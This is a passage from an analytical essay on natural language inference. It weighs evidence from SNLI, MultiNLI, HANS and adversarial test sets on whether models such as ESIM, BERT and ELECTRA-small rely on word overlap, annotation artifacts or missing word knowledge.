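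WordNet also helped more when training data were scarce. When Chen and colleagues trained ESIM on 0.8% of SNLI, about 4,000 pairs, it scored 62.4% on SNLI's test set. Using WordNet in the comparison step alone raised the score to 70.3%, and using it at all three points raised it to 72.6%. With larger training sets, WordNet gave a significant gain only in the comparison step. We would expect this if WordNet supplies some of the same knowledge as training pairs.

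KIM still got only 5.0% of the planets right, whereas the simple WordNet lookup got all of them, possibly because WordNet records Mars as an instance of a planet, not as a kind of planet, and KIM's five numbers leave out the instance relation. The 60 planet pairs are too few to affect the total much, but KIM's lower score on countries may have the same cause.

### Clues in the hypothesis

A model may learn less about words from SNLI's training pairs than their number suggests, because it can label many of them without comparing the two sentences. In 2018, two groups measured this with hypothesis-only classifiers, which never see the premise. If the hypotheses contained no clues to the label, such a classifier could do no better than always choosing the most common label, which gives 34.3% accuracy on SNLI's test set.

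Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% right with a simple classifier based on the words and two-word phrases in the hypothesis. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, removed the premise from InferSent's input and got 69.0% right.

The clues come from quick ways of writing a hypothesis to fit a label. Many captions show people doing something, and "sleeping" contradicts almost any activity. Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word $w$ points to a label $l$ with

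$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\text{number of times } w \text{ occurs with label } l}{\text{number of times } w \text{ occurs}}$$

The proportion of occurrences that were in contradictions was 0.88 for "sleeping", 0.84 for "cat" and 1.00 for "Nobody", which occurred 52 times. Gururangan and colleagues think "cat" is a sign of contradiction because so many of the photos show dogs.

Entailment and neutral hypotheses also contain clues to their labels. To write an entailment, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or deleted words. In 8.8% of entailments, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. To write a neutral hypothesis, workers often added a reason or a purpose, which made it longer. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their examples included "animals outdoors" for entailment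 and "to catch a stick" for neutral.

Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets and found that the hypothesis-only classifier's largest relative gain over always choosing the most common label was on SNLI. It did no better than that baseline on SICK, a dataset in which rules produced the sentences and people only judged the pairs. Hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that BERT, trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone, got 72% right on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

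These clues inflate the ordinary test score. Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair "Easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier labelled it correctly and "Hard" if it didn't, then ran full NLI models on both groups. Decomposable Attention got 92.4% of the Easy pairs right and 69.4% of the Hard ones, and ESIM got 92.6% and 71.3%. Since about 67% of the pairs are Easy, Decomposable Attention's overall score is about 85% (0.67 × 92.4 + 0.33 × 69.4). Nearly three quarters of its correct answers were on pairs that a classifier could label without the premise.

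The model may still have used the premise on the Easy pairs, because a pair that contains a clue can also require a real inference. For example, "animal" is a clue to entailment, but it also follows from "dog" in the premise. Some Hard pairs contain a clue that points to the wrong label, so the Hard score isn't a clean measure of ability without clues either. Accuracy on pairs with no clues probably lies between the two scores.

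The clues also make the gaps in SNLI larger than word counts suggest. If "sleeping" is enough to predict a contradiction, the model can label the pair correctly without learning that a sleeping man can't be running. Glockner and colleagues made their hypotheses by editing captions that weren't written to fit a label, so most of these clues should be missing. Their absence could explain much of the fall in accuracy. ESIM scores 65.6% on their set, not far below its 71.3% on SNLI's Hard pairs, but the comparison is loose because the two sets have very different mixtures of labels.

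### Synonym substitutions on ELECTRA-small

Unlike the models of 2018, ELECTRA-small learns from ordinary text before it is trained on SNLI, which should fill some of the gaps. But in *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets*, Sanwal found that synonym substitutions lowered its accuracy from 89.9% to 72.5%. A program replaced words in the hypotheses of SNLI's validation pairs with synonyms chosen at random from WordNet. It left nouns alone because changing a noun seemed more likely to change the meaning.

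This is compatible with the near-perfect scores on synonyms in the Glockner set. Each hypothesis there copied the premise except for one word, so a model could get the answer right from the repeated words alone. SNLI's ordinary hypotheses repeat much less of the premise, so replacing a word can remove one of the few matches. Sanwal's replacements also include words such as "babbles" and "dejected", which are probably rare in captions, while Glockner and colleagues used only words from SNLI's training data.

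The labels are a more serious problem. Sanwal reviewed the new sentences by hand for grammar and coherence but kept the original labels. WordNet groups synonyms by sense, and choosing one at random can easily give the wrong sense or a narrower word, so the original label may no longer be correct. Sanwal says people could still find the correct label in trials, but he doesn't report any relabelling, an agreement rate or the size of the set.

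In one of the paper's four examples, the premise describes a man talking on a mobile phone, and the program changed the hypothesis "A man talks on a cellphone" to "A man babbles on a cellphone". The model answered "neutral". Sanwal counts this as an error, but a man who talks isn't necessarily babbling. In another example, a woman is painting, and the program changed "The woman is sewing" to "The woman is a tailor". Sanwal also counts the model's answer of "neutral" here as an error, although he admits that a tailor can also paint.

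The third example changes "plaid" to "tartan", which is only one kind of plaid, so its label is also debatable. Only the fourth shows a clear mistake, in which the model predicted that two children opening presents must be "dejected". Four examples are too few to show how common doubtful labels are in the whole set, but if they are common, the true drop is smaller than 17 points. The result is therefore weak evidence for gaps in what ELECTRA-small learned about words.

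### How many examples a model should need

One objection is that a good learner shouldn't need examples of every word pair. Someone who knows that Mexico and Peru are countries can work out that a person can't be in both at once without having seen that contradiction before. If ESIM needs five examples of each pair, it would need 4,350 training contradictions for thirty ordinals alone, because they form 30 × 29 = 870 pairs when the order of the two sentences matters. Glockner and colleagues accept that ESIM can learn about words from enough examples, but they call this very inefficient because training data will always be limited.

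Defenders of the view can reply that the comparison with people is unfair. People learn about countries and numbers from years of conversation and reading, while a model trained on SNLI has only captions and word embeddings, which are similar for "Mexico" and "Peru". KIM is good evidence for this reply. WordNet supplies the relation between two words, but not the label that should follow from it. KIM learned from SNLI that words under the same general term tend to contradict each other, and it applied this to word pairs that SNLI doesn't cover. So a network much like ESIM can learn a general rule when its input shows how words are related.

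I find this reply convincing for word knowledge, but I think the model is still partly to blame. KIM got its word relations from WordNet, including some 3.7 million pairs of words under the same general term. ESIM had to learn such groups from its training data, and its 40.2% on unseen pairs suggests that it mostly didn't. A useful experiment would test whether the model learns something general about colours or only a list of pairs. Researchers could remove every training contradiction between "red" and "blue", keep those between other colours, retrain the model, and check whether it still recognises that red excludes blue.

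Evidence also suggests that some failures remain when the training data have no gaps. Geiger and colleagues built artificial training sets that met their own condition for fairness, using sentences with words such as "every", "some" and "no". They removed the need for word knowledge by making any two different nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs unrelated in meaning. Standard neural networks still failed to generalise as required, and only networks designed to process the two sentences together, phrase by phrase, scored well. Missing word pairs can't explain those errors, because the training sets contained everything needed to work out the new combinations.

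## The view that models match words and ignore how they combine

A network may learn what words mean without learning compositional meaning, the part of a sentence's meaning that comes from how grammar combines the words. Such a network checks whether each word of the hypothesis has a match in the premise. If every word does, it predicts "entailment", regardless of who did what to whom. The errors that Geiger and colleagues found with training sets that had no gaps fit this explanation.

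Matching words often works on SNLI. According to counts by Gururangan and colleagues, about 96% of the pairs whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis are entailments. High overlap in general is a weaker clue, since only about half of the 1,000 pairs that Dasgupta and colleagues ranked highest for overlap are entailments.

Word matching would also explain why the answers in all three errors that Achard prints changed from contradiction to entailment. But the main experiments behind this view used other models. The one most similar to Achard's ELECTRA-small is BERT.

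### How alignment and pooling lose word order

For Decomposable Attention, we can prove that word order has no effect. Parikh and colleagues represent each premise word by an embedding $a_i$ and each hypothesis word by an embedding $b_j$. A small network $F$ transforms the embeddings, and the model scores every pair of words:

$$e_{ij}=F(a_i)\cdot F(b_j)$$

It then turns the scores for each premise word into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the hypothesis words:

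$$\beta_i=\sum_j\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k\exp(e_{ik})}\,b_j$$

A second network, $G$, compares premise word $i$ with this mixture, $\beta_i$, and the model adds up the comparisons:

$$v_1=\sum_i G(a_i,\beta_i)$$

The model does the same in the other direction, from hypothesis to premise, to get $v_2$. A final classifier predicts the label from $v_1$ and $v_2$ alone.

Suppose the premise is "dog bites man", the hypothesis is "man bites dog", and $F$ gives a score of 4 to two identical words and 0 to two different ones. For each word in the premise, the matching word in the hypothesis gets a weight of exp(4)/(exp(4) + 2), or about 0.96, and the other two words get about 0.02 each. The premise's "dog" is therefore compared with a mixture that is 96% "dog", although the dog bites in the premise and is bitten in the hypothesis. "Bites" and "man" are matched just as closely.

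If the hypothesis is instead an exact copy of the premise, every score, weight and mixture stays the same, because no formula contains a word's position and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The final classifier receives the same $v_1$ and $v_2$ for both pairs, so it must give them the same label. If the model correctly answers that "dog bites man" entails itself, it must also answer that "dog bites man" entails "man bites dog". This holds whatever $F$, $G$ and the final classifier have learned, so no amount of training data can correct the error.

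Parikh and colleagues also built a version that first mixes each word with others in the same sentence, using weights that depend partly on the distance between them. This gave the model a little information about word order and raised its SNLI score by half a percentage point. Both versions still incorrectly predicted that "The horses pull the carriage, holding people and a dog, through the rain" entails "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog". Two models that use word order got this pair right.

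The proof doesn't apply to ESIM, because ESIM's first LSTM can give "dog" different numbers as the subject and as the object. Later steps can still lose the difference. Like many NLI models, ESIM uses max pooling, which combines the words' lists of numbers into one list by keeping the largest number in each position. If the embeddings were dog = (3, 1), bites = (5, 2) and man = (1, 3), the result would be (5, 3) whatever the word order.

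In *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018) point out that neither attention nor max pooling depends on word order. In most of the leading models of the time, only the recurrent layers (LSTMs) could capture how words combine, and experiments are needed to show whether they learned to do so.

### Swapped subjects and moved adjectives

Nie and colleagues trained seven models on SNLI and tested them on two kinds of pairs in which the premise and hypothesis contain the same words. For the first kind, a program made 971 hypotheses by swapping the subject and object of SNLI premises. For example, "A woman feeds a horse" would become "A horse feeds a woman". Most of these pairs are contradictions.

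For the second kind, the program took a premise with two nouns and chose an adjective that SNLI applies to both. It added the adjective to one noun in the premise and to the other in the hypothesis. An invented example is the premise "A young man helps a woman" with the hypothesis "A man helps a young woman". The premise doesn't give the woman's age, so the pair is neutral, as are most of the 1,783 pairs made this way.

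The table shows how often each model answered "entailment" and how often it gave the usual correct label. The last row comes from people who judged 100 pairs of each kind.

| Model | Sentence representation | SNLI accuracy | Swaps: entailment | Swaps: contradiction | Adjectives: entailment | Adjectives: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | LSTM layers | 86.5% | 92.5% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 4.6% |
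| G-TLSTM | Learned tree of phrases | 85.9% | 97.2% | 1.2% | 95.9% | 2.9% |
| Decomposable Attention | Unordered words | 85.0% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| ESIM | LSTM | 88.2% | 96.4% | 2.1% | 85.6% | 4.8% |
| S-TLSTM | Tree from a grammar program | 88.1% | 92.1% | 4.4% | 90.4% | 8.5% |
| DIIN | Convolutions over word matches | 88.1% | 84.9% | 4.5% | 55.0% | 44.6% |
| DR-BiLSTM | LSTM that also uses the other sentence | 88.3% | 89.7% | 5.5% | 82.1% | 9.0% |
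| People | | | 2% | 84% | 10% | 88% |

The models answered "entailment" on 85% to nearly 100% of the swaps, while people did so on only 2%. The six models with access to word order did almost as badly as Decomposable Attention, which has no access to it. Even S-TLSTM, which gets a grammatical analysis of each sentence as input, correctly labelled only 4.4% of the swaps as contradictions.

DIIN did much better on the adjectives than on the subject-object swaps. Its convolutional layers combine information from small groups of neighbouring words, and Nie and colleagues think this lets it connect an adjective with the noun beside it, whereas a subject and object are usually further apart. This suggests that the models don't ignore structure entirely, and that how much they ignore depends on their design.

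Questionable labels don't explain these errors, because the models answered "entailment", which is wrong on almost any reading. Some swaps are probably not contradictions. A man and a woman can hug each other, for example, and people called 14% of the swaps neutral. A reader who rejects the rule that both sentences describe the same event would also answer "neutral".

Nie and colleagues then made it harder for the models to learn from word order. They replaced the recurrent layers of three models with layers that process each word separately, and retrained them. ESIM's accuracy on SNLI's development pairs fell from 88.2% to 82.4%, and RSE's only from 86.5% to 85.0%. In another test, they kept the recurrent layers but shuffled the words of every training sentence. ESIM still scored 86.8% on normal sentences.

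These two results show that a model can score well on SNLI with little or no use of word order. They don't show that the original ESIM uses word order so little, because retraining produces a different model. The evidence about the original models comes from the swaps and moved adjectives. Retraining on either kind of example fixed errors on that kind but not on the other.

### Swapping words between the two sentences

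Sanchez Carmona and colleagues instead swapped a word in the premise with a related word in the hypothesis. They used pairs from SNLI's training set, so the models had already seen all the words and very similar sentences. The researchers relabelled the pairs by hand wherever the swap could change the label, and discarded pairs that no longer made sense.

They tested ESIM, Decomposable Attention and a conditional encoder, in which one LSTM encodes the premise and another encodes the hypothesis, conditioned on the result. Some word pairs were opposites, such as "sunset" and "sunrise". In others, one word was a hypernym (a more general term) of the other, such as "bridge" for "footbridge".

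| Pairs | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Conditional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites, before the swap | 97.0% | 94.6% | 82.0% |
| Opposites, after the swap | 93.3% | 94.6% | 73.2% |
| Hypernyms, before the swap | 89.8% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| Hypernyms, after the swap | 64.8% | 69.1% | 54.3% |
| Hypernyms, after a swap that changed the label | 31.5% | 50.9% | 27.1% |

Swapping opposites never changed the label, and ESIM and Decomposable Attention did well on the new pairs. Swapping hypernyms changed the label in about 42% of cases, and ESIM got only 31.5% of these right, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. Its overall accuracy was 64.8%, so it must have got about 89% of the other cases right, which is close to its accuracy before the swap. ESIM mostly repeated its old answer, which was correct only when the label hadn't changed.

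Sanchez Carmona and colleagues call this tendency insensitivity. They confirmed it by replacing one of two opposites with a word close in meaning to the other. For example, after a premise about an elderly woman, "A young mother sits down" became "An aged mother sits down", which changed the label from contradiction to neutral. ESIM made 131 errors on 294 edited pairs whose label changed, and in 100 of those errors it gave the same answer as before the edit.

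The second factor they examined is polarity, the label that a pair of words most often had in training. For example, "sunset" in the premise and "sunrise" in the hypothesis mostly occurred in contradictions, so their polarity is contradiction. After the opposites were swapped, 89% of the pairs still had contradiction as their polarity. A model could score 89% from polarity alone, without learning that opposites exclude each other in both directions. On the remaining 11%, ESIM's accuracy was 68.1% and Decomposable Attention's was 63.7%.

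Word pairs can also be unseen, meaning that no training example had the first word in the premise and the second in the hypothesis. Decomposable Attention scored 50% on the 40 swaps that produced unseen pairs of opposites, compared with 98% on pairs it had seen. Unseen hypernym pairs were no harder than the rest, perhaps because word embeddings contain some information about which of two words is more general. The result for opposites supports the data-gap explanation as much as it supports word matching, though it is based on only 40 examples.

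The 31.5% figure is weaker evidence about word order than it looks. Swapping "bridge" and "footbridge" changes which sentence contains the more specific word, but not who does what in either sentence. Decomposable Attention can represent this difference because it keeps separate totals for the premise and hypothesis. It beat ESIM by 19 points on these pairs despite having no access to word order.

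The result may also reflect memory of the training pairs. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues also tested pairs in which the premise and hypothesis were identical except for the two related words. These pairs resemble the training data less, and ESIM got 55.1% of the label-changing swaps right, compared with 31.5% in the original sentences. The researchers liken the models' behaviour to finding the most similar training example and copying its label. If so, ESIM would probably be more sensitive to such swaps in new sentences than the 31.5% suggests.

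### HANS: three shortcuts and how to test for them

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a larger test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It covers three shortcuts that a model might use in place of inference:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
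- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken string of its words. This wrongly predicts that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. This wrongly predicts that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

Every constituent of a premise is also a subsequence of it, and every subsequence consists of words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues kept the three groups separate in HANS, so no hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is a subsequence of its premise, and no hypothesis in the subsequence group is a constituent.

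They expected models to learn these shortcuts from MultiNLI because the shortcuts usually work there. Among its 392,702 training pairs, they found 2,158 where the lexical overlap shortcut gives the right answer and 261 where it doesn't. For subsequences, the counts were 1,274 and 72, and for constituents, 1,004 and 58. In 133 of the 261 exceptions to the lexical overlap shortcut, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to treat those as contradictions and keep the shortcut for everything else.

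A program generated HANS from sentence templates. Each of the three shortcuts has five templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it fails, with 1,000 examples per template, for 30,000 in total. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns that could plausibly take either role, as when a doctor visits a lawyer or the reverse. Otherwise, a model could reject a sentence like "The book read the student" as nonsense without comparing it with the premise. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each relevant construction, so unfamiliar uses of verbs are unlikely to explain the errors.

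HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and counts both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. This avoids most disputes about the same-event rule. For example, "The judge helped the actor" strictly leaves open whether the actor helped the judge, so "The actor helped the judge" is not entailed, even if some readers would call it a contradiction rather than neutral.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. One of them, SPINN, combines words in the order given by a grammatical analysis of the sentence. All four scored at least 93% wherever the correct answer was entailment. The table gives their accuracy on the examples where the shortcut fails and the correct answer is non-entailment. Random guessing would score 50%.

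| Model | MultiNLI test set | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT's accuracy varied widely between the templates behind each average. Among the lexical overlap templates, it scored 39% when the premise joins two nouns with "and", as in "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" followed by "The presidents saw the tourists". It scored 0% both on simple swaps of subject and object and on passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers" followed by "The senators helped the managers". Among the constituent templates, it scored about 50% on clauses after words like "if" and "unless", but 1% on sentences joined by "or".

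Only the lexical overlap examples directly test whether a model ignores word order. A model that follows the subsequence shortcut must use order, because the shortcut depends on an unbroken string of words. The near-zero scores in the other two columns show that the models treat repeated material as entailed, but they could do this whether or not they use order.

The sentences are also odd. In one template, the premise is "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager", which a reader can easily misread at first, and the hypothesis is "The actors presented the professors". After McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 of 200 Mechanical Turk participants who failed simple control questions, the rest got 76% of HANS right, compared with 92% for people tested on MultiNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists got 97% of HANS right. The Mechanical Turk participants were about equally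 accurate on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so the difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain the models' strong bias towards entailment.

Models show the same bias on other sentences with repeated words. Dasgupta and colleagues built comparisons whose premise and hypothesis contain the same words, like "The cat is nastier than the dog" and "The dog is nastier than the cat". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* reports that BERT got all the entailments in this set right, but only 28% of the short non-entailments and 26% of the long ones. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) finds that InferSent's errors on such comparisons also match an overlap rule, and traces the rule to SNLI's training pairs.

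McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the models' designs. They cite evidence that the same BERT model does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires it to tell subjects from objects. BERT probably had the grammatical information that the swaps require, but it didn't learn from MultiNLI to apply this information to inference. Its word matching may therefore result from a shortage of training pairs with the same words and different meanings. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training set corrected most of the errors on HANS. Decomposable Attention, by contrast, cannot solve the swaps because of its formulas.

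### The same BERT model trained 100 times

The 0% on subject-object swaps comes from a single trained model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set. But they scored between 0% and 66% on the subject-object swaps in HANS, and between 5% and 55% on all the lexical overlap examples where the shortcut fails.

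In another replication, *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019), a BERT model of the same size scored 73% on the swaps, and a larger one scored higher. The smaller model still scored below 10% on the subsequence and constituent examples where the shortcuts fail. Accuracy across the 100 runs was also fairly consistent outside the lexical overlap category, so it varied mostly on the examples that test word order.

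*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 models. One group uses grammatical features and does relatively well on lexical overlap, while the other behaves much like a bag of words and fails badly. According to earlier work it cites, the two groups also occupy separate low-error regions of parameter space, so they seem to be different solutions to the same training task.

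Some copies of BERT partly use word order after the same training, which weakens the claim that BERT ignores how words combine. These copies score almost the same on MultiNLI as the others, so there is stronger evidence that ordinary test scores can't detect the problem. Because the copies differ, a result from one training run, including Achard's 62%, might change noticeably in another.

All 100 models mislabelled the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary sentence pairs in MultiNLI's development set. Several of these pairs have high word overlap but are not entailments. In one premise, a man called Ca'daan leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle. In the hypothesis, he borrows Whitebelly. Some of the 526 pairs probably have wrong labels, but this one is clearly a contradiction.

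### Whether SNLI needs word order

A model may still score well after training on shuffled sentences because SNLI's pairs rarely require word order, not because the model is flawed. For example, a reader can work out the original caption from "field a through running dogs are two" because dogs, running and a field fit together in only one sensible way.

Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, support this objection with experiments. Their procedure takes a sentence's words in no particular order and searches for the order to which a language model assigns the highest probability. Across several kinds of English text and GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MultiNLI, they found that people could rarely rearrange a sentence's words to express something substantially different. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word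 Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that many tasks outside GLUE do require word order. They also found that models trained on shuffled text keep some information about the original order.

People can also ignore word order. *Out of Order* (2020) cites a study in which scrambled sentences produced as strong a response in people as normal ones, as long as words that belong together stayed close to each other. It also cites evidence that people overlook word order when one reading is much more plausible than the other. So a model that treats a scrambled caption like the original isn't necessarily reasoning differently from people.

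Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, measured how often models keep their answers when the test sentences are scrambled. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained encoder similar to BERT, on MultiNLI and tested it on SNLI. For each pair, they made 100 versions with every word moved from its original position. For pairs it had labelled correctly, RoBERTa also gave the correct label to 76% of the scrambled versions on average. A pure bag-of-words model would have scored 100%, because scrambling changes only the order of the words.

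Sinha and colleagues also report that RoBERTa correctly labels at least one scrambled version of 98.8% of SNLI's test pairs. This means little by itself, since a program that guessed at random 100 times would almost certainly be right at least once. The model's confidence in its correct answers was usually very high, which is better evidence against guessing.

Two NLI experts who labelled 200 scrambled MultiNLI pairs got only 58% and 38% right. Sinha and colleagues had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so the comparison shows that the model can label sentences that people find hard to interpret, but not that it is better than people at scrambled sentences in general.

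The objection defeats any argument that relies on shuffling alone. The swapped pairs remain evidence of a failure, because word order determines their label and the models still answered "entailment". The objection also helps explain these errors. If SNLI rarely requires word order, a model can do well in training without learning to use it, and its score on the ordinary test set won't show the problem.

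Nie and colleagues also looked for SNLI pairs in which the words alone are misleading. They trained a simple classifier whose only features are the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each sentence and the pairs of these words across the two sentences. They kept the 999 development pairs for which this classifier gave a wrong label a probability of at least 0.7. These are natural SNLI pairs, so a model's poor result on them can't be due to the unusual sentences found in artificial tests.

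| Model | All SNLI development pairs | 999 pairs with misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.2% | 55.3% |
| ESIM trained on shuffled words | 86.8% | 45.5% |
| ESIM without recurrent layers | 82.4% | 40.5% |
| S-TLSTM | 88.1% | 57.5% |
| Always the most common label | 33.8% | 43.3% |
| People | 88.3% | 80.8% |

Shuffling the words in the training sentences lowered ESIM's accuracy by only 1.4 points on all the pairs but by almost 10 on the misleading ones. ESIM must therefore make some use of word order when trained on normal sentences, so it doesn't ignore how words combine. But it uses this information too little, since it scored only 12 points higher than always choosing the most common label would, while people scored about 37 points higher.

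The way the subset was selected probably makes all the scores somewhat too low. Even a sensible classifier will disagree with wrong labels, so mislabelled pairs are more likely to end up in the subset. Human accuracy also falls there, from 88.3% to 80.8%. But ESIM's accuracy falls by 33 points, more than four times as much, so mislabelled pairs can explain only part of its fall. The rest could come from ignoring word order or from gaps in what ESIM had learned about words, because the simple classifier could also get pairs wrong when it had learned the relation between their words incorrectly.

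## The view that adversarial tests overstate the weakness

People also did worse on the 999 SNLI pairs with misleading words, which Nie, Wang and Bansal picked because a simple classifier got them wrong. A low score on an adversarial test may likewise depend more on how the builder chose the examples than on how well the model handles language. On this view, Achard's 62% is poor evidence of how often his classifier fails on other sentences, and no evidence about better models.

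The arithmetic supports the first of these claims. Suppose the classifier gets 91% of ordinary contradictions right and 62% of contradictions like Achard's. If a share $q$ of the contradictions in some collection are like his, its accuracy on all of them is

$$0.91(1-q)+0.62q=0.91-0.29q$$

That comes to 90.4% if $q$ is 2%, and 76.5% if $q$ is 50%. We can't estimate $q$ from Achard's test, because he wrote the examples himself instead of collecting them from ordinary text.

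### Examples chosen because a model fails on them

Some test builders ask people to write examples while watching a model's answers, then keep only the examples the model gets wrong. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that absolute scores on such sets are meaningless as measures of ability. If a model makes any mistakes at all, a patient writer can collect enough of them to build a test on which it scores 0%, whether it fails on one sentence in ten or one in a million. Similar models will also do badly on that test, however good they are in general.

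An adversarial test could also be built against people. Even careful annotators sometimes disagree with the majority about a label, and an annotator would score 0% on a test made up only of the cases where they disagreed. Bowman treats it as a separate question whether tests built this way can still rank models against each other.

Bowman also objects to citing old failures as evidence about new systems. In 2017, Jia and Liang added misleading text to passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and the best system's score fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. XLNet, a pretrained model from 2019, scored 89 on the ordinary passages and 69 on the altered ones, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that studied how pretrained models behave, and none of them studied a model released after the summer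 of 2019.

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was deliberately designed to trick that model or a similar one. Achard does all three: he names ELECTRA-small, gives 93.1% as the best SNLI score, and explains that he designed the test around the model's weaknesses. But he opens his abstract with a claim about language models in general, and results from one small network can't support that claim.

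### Filtering SNLI with 18 models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of examples matters. Bowman is one of the four authors, so the two papers aren't independent. They took ordinary validation pairs from SNLI and removed the easy ones with AFLite, an algorithm that uses a pretrained network as the adversary. They fine-tuned the adversary on a tenth of the training pairs and used it to turn every pair into a list of numbers. Then they trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data and removed each validation pair that enough of them labelled correctly. They repeated this until a round removed few further training pairs.

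They did this with 18 different adversaries and tested all 18 models on the pairs that remained each time. The models had scored between 73.4% and 93.1% on the full validation set. After filtering with the strongest adversaries, they all scored roughly 35% to 45%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The models hadn't changed, so the fall came entirely from the choice of pairs.

The filtered sets were also unreliable for comparing models. The models' ranking depended on which adversary was used, and almost every model dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained network as the model itself. Stronger adversaries left more pairs that SNLI's annotators had disagreed about. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and accuracy on them is a fair measure only if they are difficult but clear.

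Results were similar on ANLI, an NLI dataset that people wrote to fool particular models. RoBERTa-Large was the target in the second and third rounds of writing, and it scored well below chance on those examples. Most other models scored near chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better.

These criticisms only partly apply to Achard, who wrote his final 100 examples without checking the model's answers. But he found the three kinds of edit by experimenting on the same network he later tested. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test's difficulty on the model used to build it, and recommend testing a wide range of models. Even testing a second, separately trained copy of ELECTRA-small would have helped, given how much the copies of BERT differed on HANS.

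Models lose much less accuracy when researchers don't choose the edits for their effect on a model. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) replaced words that occur in both sentences of an SNLI test pair, making the same change in both places. Language models suggested the new words, which had to be more probable in context than the originals. The researchers rated 100 of the new pairs and judged 91 good. BERT's accuracy fell from 89.6% on the original pairs to 88.9% on the variants, and most of the other models also lost about a point.

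A stricter score, which counts an original pair as correct only if the model gets at least 90% of its variants right, was 4 to 9 points lower. The models are therefore somewhat inconsistent, but this drop is much smaller than Achard's 29 points. The result shows that editing a sentence doesn't in itself make it hard. But each variant replaces the same word in both sentences, which preserves the match between them, so the result doesn't show that a model can tell "on top of" from "in".

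### Sampling error and the single label

Another 100 examples written in the same way would have given a somewhat different score. If the classifier's true accuracy on such examples is $p$, its score on 100 of them will be within $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/100}$ of $p$ about 95% of the time. The 95% interval consists of every $p$ that is this close to the observed score:

$$|0.62-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

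Solving this gives an interval of about 52% to 71%. Sampling error can't explain the fall, since 91% is far above this range, but it does rule out finer conclusions. If one kind of edit accounted for 33 of the examples and the classifier got 62% of those right, the interval for that kind would be roughly 45% to 76%. The calculation also leaves out other sources of variation, such as the randomness of training and Achard's skill at writing difficult examples.

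ELECTRA-small makes the most mistakes on neutral pairs, and Achard's test has none. The model's score on that test should therefore be compared with its accuracy of about 91% on ordinary contradictions, not its overall accuracy of 89.2%. This widens the gap from 27 points to 29, so it does not support the view that the test overstates the weakness.

A more serious problem is that every example in Achard's test has the label "contradiction". A program that always gave that answer would score 100% on this test, but only about a third on SNLI's. A higher score could therefore mean that a model is better at distinguishing similar details, or just that it answers "contradiction" more often. ELECTRA-small's 62% could even overstate its ability, if it tends to answer "contradiction" when a sentence is unfamiliar.

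Matching each contradiction with an entailment would fix this, because a program that always answered "contradiction" would then score 50%. For example, the edited lunch premise could also be paired with "Two men want to eat lunch", which it entails. Without such pairs, Achard's test can show that a model misses contradictions, but not that a higher-scoring model understands the sentences better.

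### Whether the labels are right

Achard wrote and labelled all 100 pairs himself, and he reports neither a second annotator nor a human score. When Bowman and colleagues asked four more workers to label SNLI pairs, the majority label differed from the author's in 6.8% of cases, and another 2.0% had no majority. If Achard's labels are about as reliable, roughly nine of his 100 are doubtful.

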